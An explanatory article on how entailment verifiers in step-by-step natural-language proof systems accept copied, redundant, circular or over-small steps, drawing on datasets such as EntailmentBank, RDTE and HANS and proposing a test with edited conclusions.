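# Trivial, redundant and over-small steps accepted by entailment verifiers

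## What an entailment verifier checks in a step-by-step proof

An entailment verifier is a model that takes the premises and conclusion of one reasoning step, written in ordinary sentences, and returns a score for whether the conclusion follows. Researchers in natural language processing use verifiers to check provers, which are models that answer a question by writing out an argument in short steps. Verifiers catch many bad inferences, but an accurate one will also accept a step whose conclusion only repeats a premise, because the inference is valid even though it doesn't advance the argument. Some provers also write only very small or cautious steps, because a strict verifier rejects larger ones. Both problems arise because the verifier receives one step at a time and scores only whether its conclusion follows.

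### Entailment and its three labels

Most work on verifiers takes its notion of "follows" from Recognizing Textual Entailment, a series of shared research tasks that began in 2005. The definition behind the tasks, written by Ido Dagan and colleagues, is that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the meaning of the text. The relation is directional. The textbook chapter *Recognizing Textual Entailment*, which builds on this definition, uses a sample news item reporting that BMI bought the Houston-based company LexCorp for $2 billion. A reader can infer that BMI acquired an American company, but someone who knows only that BMI acquired an American company cannot infer the company's name or the price.

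Background knowledge, such as where Houston is, may supplement the text, but a true sentence that the text does nothing to support counts as not entailed. So a verifier that follows the definition rejects a true conclusion if its premises are unrelated to it.

This standard is looser than that of classical semantics, where the hypothesis has to hold in every possible circumstance in which the text holds. The recognition tasks required only that a human reader would judge the hypothesis most likely true. That suits everyday sentences, from which little follows with certainty, but it leaves each annotator to decide how much a reader may take for granted. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) blame this vagueness for noisy labels in earlier collections of proof steps.

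In the simplest version of the task, a system chooses between "entailed" and "not entailed". A finer version splits "not entailed" into "contradiction" and "unknown". A hypothesis contradicts the text if a reader would call it highly unlikely given the text, as with the claim that BMI paid $3.4 billion for LexCorp. If the text doesn't settle the matter, the label is "unknown". For example, the news item describes LexCorp as employee-owned, which leaves open whether BMI is too. Most later work calls the problem natural-language inference and uses the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. In a proof, either neutral or contradiction is a reason to reject a step, so a proof verifier often has only two classes, valid and invalid. Its score is the probability it assigns to "valid".

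### Trees, forward steps and backward steps

One entailment judgment covers one inference, and most arguments need several. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) set the standard form for chaining these judgments. The leaves of an entailment tree are given facts, the inner nodes are intermediate conclusions, and the root is the hypothesis, usually a question and its answer rewritten as one statement. A tree is valid if the children of each non-leaf node together entail it.

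EntailmentBank contains 1,840 entailment trees for grade-school science questions. Trained annotators built them by hand, taking about 20 minutes per question, and a different annotator reviewed the individual steps. The average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps, and a typical step combines two facts into a third. Half the trees have only one or two steps, and the longest have 17.

EntailmentBank's annotators were asked to write fine-grained steps, each with a single inference, and to spell out in the trees whatever a young child would need to know. The steps are small to suit that intended reader. Entailment itself sets no step size, and a reader with more background would accept several of these inferences combined into one step. A prover trained on EntailmentBank learns its typical step size from these trees.

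The shortest useful tree has two leaves and a root. Todor Mihaylov and colleagues put a question about armor in the title of the paper that introduced the OpenBookQA question set, *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018), and a later system answered it with this proof:

- armor is made of metal;
- metal conducts electricity;
- so a suit of armor conducts electricity.

A prover can build this tree in either direction. In a forward step, it starts from facts it already has, here the two about metal, and writes a new conclusion from them. In a backward step, it starts from the hypothesis about the suit of armor and proposes premises that would together entail it. It then treats each premise as a new hypothesis and repeats the process until it reaches statements that need no further support. The finished trees look the same, and so does the entailment question about each step, but a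 forward prover can derive true conclusions that are irrelevant to the hypothesis, while a backward prover can propose false premises.

### Prover and verifier

The armor proof comes from *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022), a backward system that uses a single language model trained for three tasks. Given a hypothesis, the model generates candidate premises. Given a statement, it returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether the statement is true. Given premises and a hypothesis, it returns another such number for whether the inference is valid, regardless of whether the premises are true. For the hypothesis that a paperclip is made of metal, the model generated the premises that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal. It scored the first premise at 0.995 and the inference at 0.998.

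Truth and validity need separate checks because a step can pass one and fail the other. An early version of Entailer argued that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The inference is valid, but the second premise is false. To teach the model the difference, Tafjord and colleagues ran this version on wrong answers, collected the bad proofs it wrote, and had crowdworkers label each premise and each inference separately.

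Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, present NLProofS, which builds proofs forward from the supporting facts using two separate models. A prover takes the hypothesis, the supporting facts and the proof so far, and proposes several next steps. A smaller classifier, the verifier, scores the validity of each step from 0 to 1. Some earlier forward systems hid the hypothesis from the prover, because a prover given the hypothesis tends to output it whether or not the premises support it. Those provers produced many valid but irrelevant steps. NLProofS gives the prover the hypothesis and relies on the verifier to catch unsupported inferences. When Yang and colleagues judged 100 steps from each system by hand, 77% of the full system's steps were valid, against 65% for the same prover without verifier-guided search and 43% for EntailmentWriter,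 an earlier model by Dalvi and colleagues that generates the whole tree at once.

The step score is the number the verifier gives a single step. A system rejects any step that scores below its threshold, which is 0.5 in Entailer. Aggregation is the rule for combining the step scores into one score for the whole proof, such as taking their minimum or product.

Filtering or training a prover with a verifier is meant to produce arguments that a weaker checker, human or machine, can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained large provers against much smaller verifiers on grade-school mathematics. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the provers' honest solutions more accurately. But the provers gave fewer correct answers, which Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier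 Games*, report as 60% against 80% for a prover trained on correctness alone. Because those verifiers scored whole solutions, the experiment supports the general aim but doesn't show whether scoring each step would also make proofs easier to follow.

### A copied premise is a valid step

Suppose the prover has the two facts about armor and metal and has to write a conclusion. The table shows four conclusions it might write, with the label a correct verifier would give each.

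| Conclusion | Label | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| a suit of armor conducts electricity | entailment | reaches the hypothesis |
| metal conducts electricity | entailment | none: it was already a premise |
| a suit of armor is expensive | neutral | step rejected |
| a suit of armor blocks electric current | contradiction | step rejected |

The label in the second row is correct. Premises entail a conclusion if a reader who accepts them would accept the conclusion, and a reader who accepts both premises has already accepted each one. A conclusion that copies a premise is therefore entailed, whatever the other premises are. This also holds under the classical definition, so a stricter reading of entailment would not remove the problem. Copying is, if anything, the safest step a prover can write, because it needs no further assumption, whereas the inference about armor assumes that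 a suit of armor is metal all through. A tree that repeats the same fact ten times in a chain still has children that entail their parent at every node, so it counts as valid.

Provers do write steps that only repeat a premise. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the hypothesis was that planting trees prevents soil from washing away. The premises were that planting trees increases the number of trees in an environment and that tree roots reduce soil erosion. EntailmentWriter repeated the first premise with a grammatical error, while NLProofS concluded that planting trees decreases soil erosion. Yang and colleagues consider copying typical of a model that has difficulty generating a conclusion.

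The paper's table of examples lists the copied step as invalid, while an appendix describes steps of this kind as "technically valid but not useful", which is the better description. According to the appendix, the researchers also trained their verifier to reject copies. That is sensible, but the resulting score then combines whether the conclusion follows with whether the step was worth taking.

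Copying does more damage in a backward proof. A forward copy only repeats a fact the system already had, so it wastes a step but cannot make a false hypothesis look proved. A backward prover can "prove" that a suit of armor conducts electricity from the premise that electricity can pass through a suit of armor. If the leaves must come from a fixed list of facts, as in EntailmentBank, such a proof fails unless the reworded claim is on the list. Entailer instead writes its own premises and stops at statements it scores as very likely true, so nothing outside the model prevents it from supporting a hypothesis with a rewording of the same hypothesis. The entailment score will be close to 1, and the proof will be about as reliable as the model's unaided guess about the reworded sentence.

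Tafjord and colleagues found that, of 500 test questions, the model got 51 right when it answered directly but wrong when it answered by proof. They attributed 20% of these failures to near-tautologies, proofs in which one premise nearly repeats the hypothesis. That is only about ten questions, too few to estimate a rate for other systems. When they had people rate Entailer's explanations, they asked separately whether the conclusion clearly followed from the premises and whether the explanation did more than restate the conclusion in different words.

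The usual verifier cannot judge whether a step advances the proof, because it receives only that step, without the hypothesis or the earlier steps. In NLProofS, the prover does receive the hypothesis, and the search ranks each candidate step by the average of the verifier's score and the prover's likelihood for it. When Yang and colleagues searched on verifier scores alone, the share of EntailmentBank proofs that completely matched the reference tree fell from 33.3% to 29.7%. That is lower than the 31.8% they got with no search, even though the verifier had been trained to reject conclusions that copy a premise. The measure is harsh, since it penalizes good proofs that differ from the annotators' tree. On RuleTaker, a benchmark of simple sentences generated from templates, the verifier's score was enough by itself. Real prose allows far more conclusions that are true and valid but don't help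 prove the hypothesis.

A verifier can't simply require each step to add new information, because entailment makes "new" hard to define. The textbook chapter on the recognition tasks describes how a summarization system can avoid repetition by leaving out any sentence that the summary so far entails. Every valid proof step would fail this test, including the armor step, because its premises always entail its conclusion. The armor step still connects two facts that a reader may know without ever having put them together.

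Tafjord and colleagues describe that benefit in terms of the model's own scores. Entailer had low confidence about whether a suit of armor conducts electricity but high confidence in both premises, so the proof replaced an uncertain claim with two more certain ones. It already had high confidence that Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system, and splitting that claim into the premises that the largest planet has the greatest mass and that Jupiter has the greatest mass did not obviously make the question easier. Entailer therefore keeps a backward step only if the proof scores higher than the hypothesis alone. This rule prunes needless steps like the Jupiter one, but it can still let a near-tautology through if the reworded hypothesis happens to score slightly higher than the original.

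## Which valid steps count as restatement, redundancy or too small a move

Entailer's pruning rule compares two scores, and a near-tautology can win the comparison. A better filter needs a definition of the fault itself, precise enough that two people applying it to the same step would agree. "Trivial" covers several faults, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

### Working definitions

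The table gives a definition of each fault and an example from the armor proof.

| Fault | Working definition | Armor example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward restatement | The conclusion copies or paraphrases a premise. | From "armor is made of metal" and "metal conducts electricity", the prover concludes "metals are conductors of electricity". |
| Backward restatement | A proposed premise copies or paraphrases the hypothesis. | To prove "a suit of armor conducts electricity", the prover proposes "metal conducts electricity" and "a suit of armor conducts electricity". |
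| Irrelevance | A premise gives the conclusion no support, whatever other premises stand beside it. | "Conductivity is measured in siemens per meter" |
| Redundancy | Deleting a premise or step, and keeping the rest, does not weaken support for the conclusion. | "Armor is made of metal", beside "armor is made of iron" and "iron is a metal" |
| Circularity | A statement rests, through one or more steps, on itself. | Armor conducts electricity because current passes through it, and current passes through it because it conducts electricity. |
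| Over-small step | A valid step that is not a copy moves the proof so little that many are needed where one would do. | The prover first concludes that armor is made of a material that conducts electricity, and only then that armor conducts electricity. |

A backward restatement makes no progress, because the prover still has to prove the same goal, now one level deeper in the tree.

Every irrelevant premise is redundant, because removing it never weakens the inference, but a redundant premise can still be relevant. For example, "armor is made of metal" is highly relevant to whether armor conducts electricity, but it is redundant if two other premises already imply it. A verifier will usually accept a step with an irrelevant or redundant premise, because adding a premise rarely makes a valid inference invalid.

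In a circular argument, unlike a restatement, each step may look reasonable by itself. The fault is in the chain, so a verifier that receives one step at a time cannot find it. The system therefore needs a record of which statements lie above the current one in the tree. Using the same statement on two separate branches is ordinary, harmless reuse.

Over-small steps are the hardest to define, because whether a step is too small depends on the reader. Most adults would find the two-step version of the armor proof slow, but a careful reader might prefer it, because the second step depends on the assumption that an object conducts electricity if its material does. That assumption fails for armor with an insulating coat.

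### How RDTE scores a decomposition

Earlier collections of labelled proof steps asked annotators one broad question, in effect whether the reasoning went wrong. Weir and colleagues split that question into narrower ones. Their dataset, RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), contains about 1,000 decompositions, each pairing a hypothesis with the two or three premises that GPT-4 or ChatGPT proposed for it during a backward search. Of the decompositions, 267 come from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and 775 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia.

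The scheme borrows from informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed in 1977 that a good argument has premises that are relevant to the conclusion, acceptable to the audience, and sufficient to make the conclusion reasonable to believe. RDTE replaces acceptability with factuality where it can, adds redundancy, and has annotators score four facets from 1 to 5:

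- factuality, which is whether a premise is true (for the science questions only, since few annotators would know facts such as an actor's birth year);
- relevance, which is whether a premise bears on the conclusion;
- redundancy, which is whether a premise contains something the other premises lack, so that 5 means entirely new information and 1 means fully redundant;
- sufficiency, a single score for whether the premises together establish the hypothesis.

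A decomposition with a sufficiency score of 4 or 5 counts as valid. Weir and colleagues added a redundancy criterion to the traditional ones because proving the same information twice wastes part of the search budget.

Annotators use separate removal tests for irrelevance and redundancy. For relevance, the annotator considers a premise in isolation and asks whether removing it would change how well the conclusion is supported. For redundancy, the annotator removes the premise but keeps the others. The isolation test is too harsh if read literally. "Iron is a metal" doesn't mention armor, so by itself it does not support the claim that armor conducts electricity. But it is essential in the proof "armor is made of iron, iron is a metal, metal conducts electricity", and it has the top relevance score in the worked examples that Weir and colleagues gave GPT-4. The annotation guide fixes this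 by having the annotator also ask whether any decomposition, however pedantic, would need the fact. If none would, relevance can be at most 2. The definition of irrelevance in the table above follows this version.

The sufficiency score depends on the other three through a list of more than 30 conditions. The conditions that matter most for trivial steps are these:

| Condition | Sufficiency score |
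|---|---|
| A premise restates the conclusion without adding or removing information | at most 2 |
| At least two of these are present: a redundant fact, an untrue fact, an irrelevant fact, missing information | at most 2 |
| Only one fact remains after the annotator deletes the redundant and irrelevant ones | at most 3, or 2 if that fact does not fully entail the conclusion |
| Proving one premise amounts to proving all the others | at most 3 |
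| Two premises entail the conclusion perfectly and a third is essentially redundant | 4 |

A superfluous third premise lowers the score by one point, and the step still passes. A step that restates its conclusion fails because its score is capped. Annotators ignore the cap only if one premise paraphrases the hypothesis and another links the two wordings.

RDTE needs a separate rule for restatement because the removal test flags the wrong premise as redundant. Suppose the hypothesis "a suit of armor conducts electricity" is supported by two premises, "metal conducts electricity" and "a suit of armor conducts electricity". The conclusion still follows if the annotator deletes the premise about metal, but not if the annotator deletes the restated hypothesis. The test therefore marks the metal premise as redundant and the restatement as necessary, so a filter based on it would keep the restatement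 and remove the only useful fact.

The human annotators and GPT-4 had slightly different instructions for handling restatement. Under their guide, the annotators tick a box if a premise restates the whole conclusion and leave its redundancy score alone. The prompt for GPT-4 defines a redundancy score of 1 as completely restating another premise or the hypothesis, so "a suit of armor conducts electricity" gets a 1 in its worked examples. Weir and colleagues also used GPT-4 to score about 24,000 decompositions in each of the two domains, and those redundancy scores mix restatement with redundancy.

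The conditions do not penalize over-small steps. In one worked example, the statement to prove is that the Moon and Earth are two objects. The decomposition into "Earth is an object" and "the Moon is an object" gets a sufficiency score of 5, although it does little more than split the statement at "and".

### What the RDTE labels show

Only 27% of the decompositions earned a sufficiency score of 4 or 5. Annotators rated at least one premise irrelevant (3 or lower) in 49% of them and at least one redundant in 36%. Among the items with factuality scores, 28% had at least one untrue premise. These percentages cover the raw suggestions that two language models made during a search, including suggestions supporting wrong answers. They therefore measure how much a filter has to remove, not how often a finished proof is faulty. The published analysis gives no separate figure for restated hypotheses,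 although annotators had a tick box for them.

The shares for irrelevance and redundancy don't fit the paper's definitions. A footnote defines every irrelevant premise as redundant, so the redundant share should be at least as large as the irrelevant one. The gap arises because the scoring guide bases redundancy on whether a premise adds information that the other premises lack, and an irrelevant premise usually does. In the worked examples, the fact about siemens per meter scores 1 for relevance and 5 for redundancy. The 36% therefore counts premises that duplicate others, and it understates how many premises a prover could delete.

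Before discussing their disagreements, the RDTE annotators agreed on 79% of the valid-or-invalid labels, compared with 70% for the steps that Tafjord and colleagues collected with Entailer and 61% for a later collection of steps written by GPT-3. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53 for RDTE, against 0.34 and 0.31 for the other two collections. Some of the improvement may come from the annotators rather than the protocol, because four of the paper's authors did the labelling after working through examples together to write the conditions, whereas Tafjord and colleagues used crowdworkers. The RDTE annotators still disagreed a good deal, which Weir and colleagues attribute mostly to slips such as overlooking a condition. Even with the cleaned labels, no classifier they tested combined high precision with high recall.

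### Redundancy in explanations that people wrote

People also include premises that their arguments don't need. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, examined human explanations from three datasets that researchers use to train and test language models. Worldtree's explanations of answers to science questions have about six sentences each, QASC's have two facts per question, and e-SNLI's have a single sentence saying why one short description entails another.

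The researchers rewrote each problem as a set of premises and a conclusion, translated both into first-order logic, and checked whether the conclusion followed. An explanation counted as "valid, but redundant" if the argument was formally valid but some premises were not used in the derivation. The table shows the share of explanations in each category.

| Category | Worldtree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
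|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| Valid, but redundant premises | 26.5% | 7.8% | 31.4% | 21.9% |
| Missing a plausible premise | 38.8% | 21.6% | 17.6% | 26.0% |
| Logical error | 6.1% | 17.6% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| No discernible argument | 16.3% | 35.3% | 9.8% | 20.5% |

On average, 42.3% of the explanations were valid, and just over half of those were redundant. In Worldtree, which has the longest explanations, about two-thirds of the valid ones were redundant. These numbers are rough. The researchers drew 100 explanations from each dataset, but the percentages correspond to whole-number counts out of 49 or 51, which suggests that each dataset's figures are based on about 50. If so, the QASC figure for redundancy represents four explanations. The two annotators chose the same category for 72% of the items they both labelled.

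Valentino and colleagues' redundant category also includes restatement, where an argument's conclusion simply repeats one of several premises. In one e-SNLI example, the premise is that four people are bandaging a head wound, and the hypothesis is that people are bandaging an injured head. The annotator's explanation was that people are bandaging an injured head wound, and a better one is hard to imagine. In many e-SNLI items, the words of the conclusion are a subset of the words of the premise, so the inference needs no further knowledge and any explanation is redundant. A high rate of redundancy can therefore indicate easy problems as well as padding.

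Formal logic is also stricter than the standard most verifiers apply. One Worldtree question asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the right answer is seed type. The explanation is that seed type is inherited and that the environment affects acquired characteristics. Valentino and colleagues classified this explanation as missing a premise, even after charitably reading the second part as "only acquired characteristics", because it lacks the premise that anything affected by a change in the environment is affected by the environment. Few readers would notice the gap, and most would consider a step that filled it too small, but first-order logic requires that step.

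### Hard cases

Suppose a prover supports the armor hypothesis with "armor is made of metal", "armor consists of metal" and "metal conducts electricity". The first two premises are paraphrases, so either can be removed, but not both. A program that tests each premise against the full set and deletes everything it flags will delete both and break the proof. RDTE avoids this by giving the low redundancy score only to the second of two paraphrases.

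The safe procedure is to delete one premise at a time and retest the rest after each deletion, but the result can still depend on the order. Given "armor is made of iron", "iron is a metal", "armor is made of metal" and "metal conducts electricity", any one of the first three can be removed without breaking the entailment. If the program deletes "armor is made of metal" first, the three remaining premises are all necessary. If it deletes "armor is made of iron" first, "iron is a metal" becomes unnecessary too, and two premises remain. A count of redundant premises is therefore hard to interpret without the procedure that produced it.

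Dropping half of a conjunction, as in going from "armor is heavy and made of metal" to "armor is made of metal", weakens the premise rather than paraphrasing it. An entailment model can detect the difference by scoring the pair in both directions, since a paraphrase passes both ways and a weakened statement passes only one. In a forward proof, this step is best treated as over-small, because the next inference could usually have used the whole conjunction.

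The same move is worse than a plain restatement when a prover works backward. To prove that a suit of armor conducts electricity, a prover might propose that a suit of armor is heavy and conducts electricity, which leaves it with the original hypothesis and an additional claim to prove. The two-way test misses this, as does RDTE's cap if read literally, because the cap applies to premises that neither add nor remove information. RDTE's rule about a single remaining fact would catch it, because any companion premise would be redundant. But that rule is too blunt for general use, since a prover can reasonably support "something in the hall conducts electricity" with "the suit of armor in the hall conducts electricity", which also entails the hypothesis by itself. The fault to look for is a premise that contains the entire hypothesis.

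**Unfolding a definition.** "A suit of armor lets electric current through" means the same as "a suit of armor conducts electricity", so it passes the two-way test for a paraphrase. The rewording can still be useful if the available facts use the other wording. RDTE's exception covers this case if the prover also writes the linking premise, "to conduct electricity is to let electric current through". That is a good rule for deciding whether the step is legitimate, but a step can meet it without making progress, because the reworded claim still needs support. A prover could also get around the cap by attaching a definition to every restatement. The exception is safest in a system whose leaves must come from a trusted list of facts, because there the rewording helps only if it leads to one of them.

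**Two independent pieces of evidence.** A proof could argue that armor conducts electricity because it is made of metal, and also report that someone measured a current through a suit of armor. Either line of support is enough alone, so both are redundant under the removal test. If the premises are certain, that is correct, and a search that proves both does unnecessary work. If they are uncertain, the second line strengthens the support for the conclusion. For example, if each line independently has an 80% chance of being sound, the probability that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. Two paraphrases of the same premise offer no such gain, because they are true or false together. Most verifiers cannot detect this difference, since they judge whether the conclusion follows if the premises are true.

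**Checking a result again.** The clearest rule for labelling repeated checks comes from work on mathematical reasoning, where models often verify an answer several times. *ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to solve problems in fewer words, used three language models to sort the steps of correct solutions into necessary, redundant and uncertain. Under its instructions, verifying a result that is already correct is usually redundant. A verification step counts as necessary only if it finds and corrects an error or adds essential justification. Deriving the correct answer again by another method is also usually redundant.

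The rule works only in hindsight. A check that finds a mistake and one that finds nothing can be identical until the result comes in, and the labelling models had information that a prover still at work lacks, namely that the final answer was right. For an entailment proof, it makes more sense to count a second check as a repeat if it uses the same premises as the first, and as independent evidence if it uses different ones.

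To make their labels more reliable, Nie and colleagues kept only the steps on which all three labelling models agreed, and they chose 300 questions that the model they studied nearly always answered correctly. They explain that on harder problems, exploration can look redundant and still lead to the solution. Even on the easy questions, Krippendorff's alpha among the labelling models was only 0.59 for one set of solutions and 0.64 for another. Their "redundant" label is also broader than the one used for proof steps, because it includes erroneous steps that contribute nothing.

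### Why "adds nothing" depends on the reader

Several of these cases turn on whether a step adds anything, and that question raises an old problem in the philosophy of logic. On the classical account, the information in a statement is the set of possibilities it rules out, so a less probable statement carries more information. D’Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, give the standard measure in bits:

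INF(P) = −log₂ Pr(P)

Suppose the two armor premises have a joint probability of 1/8, so together they carry 3 bits of information. A valid conclusion rules out only possibilities that its premises already rule out, so adding it leaves the probability at 1/8 and the information at 3 bits. The information gain is therefore zero for "a suit of armor conducts electricity", for a copied premise, and for every theorem of mathematics given its axioms.

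The looser standard that verifiers use doesn't help, because the gain then measures only how far the premises fall short of supporting the conclusion. If the premises make a conclusion 95% likely, the gain is −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. If they make it 50% likely, the gain is 1 bit. A prover that maximized the gain would therefore learn to make unsupported claims.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" in 1973, asking what the point of logic and mathematics is if deduction never gives anyone new information. Carl Hempel had answered in 1945 that a theorem can be psychologically new to us even though it asserts nothing beyond the postulates, just as "this figure is a triangle" repeats part of "this figure is a right triangle". Michael Dummett found it absurd to hold that deduction gives no new information, since this implies that anyone who accepts the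 axioms of a theory already knows all its theorems. Ludwig Wittgenstein had suggested that a suitable notation would let us recognize every valid inference by inspection. A truth table does this for simple sentences joined by "and", "or" and "not", but no mechanical procedure can do it for first-order logic in general. Hintikka thought it nearly absurd to measure what we know by a quantity that we cannot always calculate.

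Hintikka's own solution, in *Surface Information and Depth Information*, was to distinguish two kinds of information. Depth information is the classical quantity, which deduction never increases. Surface information is computable, and it grows when an inference brings new individuals into the argument. By this measure, inferences that depend only on "and", "or" and "not" are completely uninformative. D'Agostino and Floridi object that, in general, even these probably can't be unpacked with a feasible amount of computation. They grade such inferences by how much "virtual information" they need, meaning assumptions that the premises do not contain but the reasoner must temporarily adopt. For example, suppose a suit of armor is either iron or steel, and conducts electricity in each case. To conclude that it conducts electricity, the reasoner has to assume that it is iron, then assume that it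 is steel, without knowing either. An inference that needs no virtual information is uninformative in their strict sense. The more deeply such assumptions are nested, the more informative the inference is and the more computation it takes to check.

Neither proposal can be used unchanged to test proof steps. The ordinary armor inference brings in no new individual and needs no temporary assumption, so under both proposals it would count as uninformative, just like a step that copies its premises. Both measure how logically difficult an inference is, but the armor step is easy and is valuable for the connection it makes.

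The useful part of this work is its attention to reasoners with limited resources. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) treats the ideal reasoner of the classical account as a limit that real reasoners approach as their computing power grows. The corresponding definition for proof steps is that a step adds nothing for a particular reader if that reader would reach the final conclusion just as easily without it, given the same earlier statements and effort.

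An exact copy of a premise adds nothing for a reader who can see the premise. A paraphrase may help a reader who does not know that the two wordings mean the same thing. An over-small step may be indispensable to a weak reader even though it adds nothing for a strong one. A designer can therefore use the same filter for copies with every audience, but has to choose a reader before setting a minimum step size. V-information, a machine learning measure of how much a specified family of models can extract from a text, requires the same choice.

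## Testing whether a verifier accepts copied and padded steps

A verifier is likely to give copies high scores for two reasons. First, "entailment" is the correct label for a copy. Second, classifiers trained on the usual collections of sentence pairs learn to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, and a copy shares every word with its premise.

A verifier may accept a copied step because the premises do entail it, or because the step shares words with them. If entailment is the only reason, a separate filter for copies is enough. If the verifier relies on shared words, it will also accept false conclusions that rearrange the premises, and it may score a small step that reuses their wording above a larger step that doesn't. A high score on a copy doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a useful test also needs other kinds of step.

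### Word overlap as a shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for the shortcut in MNLI, then a standard crowdsourced training set for entailment classifiers, with 392,702 pairs. They counted the pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The table lists three versions of the shortcut, from broadest to narrowest, with the number of MNLI pairs that support and contradict each.

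| Shortcut: assume the premise entails... | Pairs for | Pairs against | A mistake it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence built from its words | 2,158 | 261 | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "the doctor paid the actor" |
| any unbroken run of its words | 1,274 | 72 | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "the actor danced" |
| any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | 1,004 | 58 | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "the artist slept" |

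A classifier that answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the hypothesis's words would be right for 89% of these pairs. The 261 exceptions do little to discourage this shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a classifier can handle those with a separate rule about negation. A hypothesis copied verbatim from the premise fits all three versions of the shortcut.

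To find out whether classifiers had learned the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS. They wrote ten sentence templates for each version of the shortcut, five for valid inferences and five for invalid ones, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. In all 30,000 pairs, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, so a classifier that relies on overlap will answer "entailment" every time and be right half the time. They also chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, because a classifier could otherwise have rejected a hypothesis such as "the book read the student" for being absurd.

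"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MNLI. BERT, the strongest, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. All four were nearly perfect on the valid half of HANS, but most scores on the invalid half were below 10%, and guessing would give 50%. BERT never recognized that sentences like "the judge called the lawyer" fail to entail "the lawyer called the judge". Its best result on the invalid half was about 50%, on clauses that follow words like "if" and "unless".

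The valid half of HANS includes inferences that would be over-small steps in a proof. BERT accepted 98% of conclusions that kept only one of two subjects, such as "the professor shouted" from "the actor and the professor shouted". It accepted every conclusion that dropped an adjective or an object, such as "the author read" from "the author read the book". These answers are correct, and they show that a classifier of this kind could easily accept very small steps.

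None of the templates produces an exact copy, but McCoy and colleagues used copies as an attention check in a separate experiment with people. Each participant judged 67 pairs, of which five had identical premises and hypotheses and five were simple negations. The researchers excluded the 105 of 200 participants who got any of these ten wrong. The excluded participants had spent about half as long on each pair as the others. Anyone collecting human labels for proof steps can add copies for the same purpose.

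Retraining removed much of the problem. The researchers added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to MNLI, about 8% of its original size, and three of the four models then did very well on HANS. The fourth was a model that ignores word order. But when the added data left out some of the templates, BERT sometimes began rejecting valid inferences. It had accepted every valid inference from a passive sentence to an active one, such as "the tourists supported the authors" from "the authors were supported by the tourists". After training on added data that included invalid passive examples but no valid ones, it accepted none. In another experiment, its acceptance of conclusions that kept one of two subjects fell from 98% to 38%. A designer who trains a verifier not to rely on word overlap should therefore check that it still accepts good steps.

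Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018) tried to weaken word overlap as a cue when they built an earlier dataset, *SCITAIL*. They turned school science questions and their correct answers into hypotheses, then used the words of each question and answer to retrieve premises from a large collection of web text. Every premise therefore shared words with its hypothesis, even when it didn't support it. For the hypothesis that stems transport water through a system of tubes, one retrieved sentence described thin, hollow tubes in a tree's wood, and another gave instructions for inserting a cut stem into tubing. Five crowdworkers labelled each sentence. The final dataset has 10,101 entailed pairs and 16,925 neutral ones.

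The method raised overlap for both labels but did not make it equal. In SciTail's entailed pairs, the premise contained on average 67% of the hypothesis's words, excluding very common ones such as "the", against 48% in neutral pairs. In SNLI, an earlier collection in which crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, the figures were 65% and 45%, so the gap hardly changed. A simple model that compared short sequences of words got about 70% of SciTail's test pairs right, compared with 60.3% for always answering "neutral". The best existing neural model reached 72.3%, and Khot and colleagues' new model reached 77.3%. Overlap was still a useful cue, even though SciTail was built to make it less useful. Anyone training a verifier can compare average overlap for each label before relying on the data.

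### A test with edited steps

Neither HANS nor SciTail measures how often a classifier accepts a proof step that copies a premise, and both are too old to show how a current language model would behave as a verifier. But a direct test is easy to run on any verifier that returns a score.

The tester starts with steps, for example from EntailmentBank, that people have judged both valid and useful. For each step, the tester keeps the premises and replaces the conclusion with several edited versions. The table shows one conclusion of each kind for the premises "armor is heavy and made of metal" and "metal conducts electricity".

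| Version | Conclusion to score | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | a suit of armor conducts electricity | entailment |
| Verbatim copy | metal conducts electricity | entailment |
| Paraphrase of a premise | electric current passes through metal | entailment |
| Half a conjunction dropped | armor is made of metal | entailment |
| Vaguer version | some objects conduct electricity | entailment |
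| Tautology | a suit of armor either conducts electricity or doesn't | depends on the definition |
| Repeat of an earlier step | the original conclusion again, from the same premises | entailment |
| Invalid control | heavy things conduct electricity | not entailed |

A program can make the copies and repeats. A language model can write the other versions, but a person should check them, because a careless paraphrase may change the meaning and therefore the correct label.

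For each version, the tester calculates the share of steps that score above the verifier's threshold, the mean score, and the share of cases in which the edited step outscores its own original. The last number matters most for a system that ranks candidate steps by score, since it shows how often a trivial step would rank above the original. About 200 original steps are enough for a first look, giving a measured acceptance rate of 90% a margin of error of about four percentage points.

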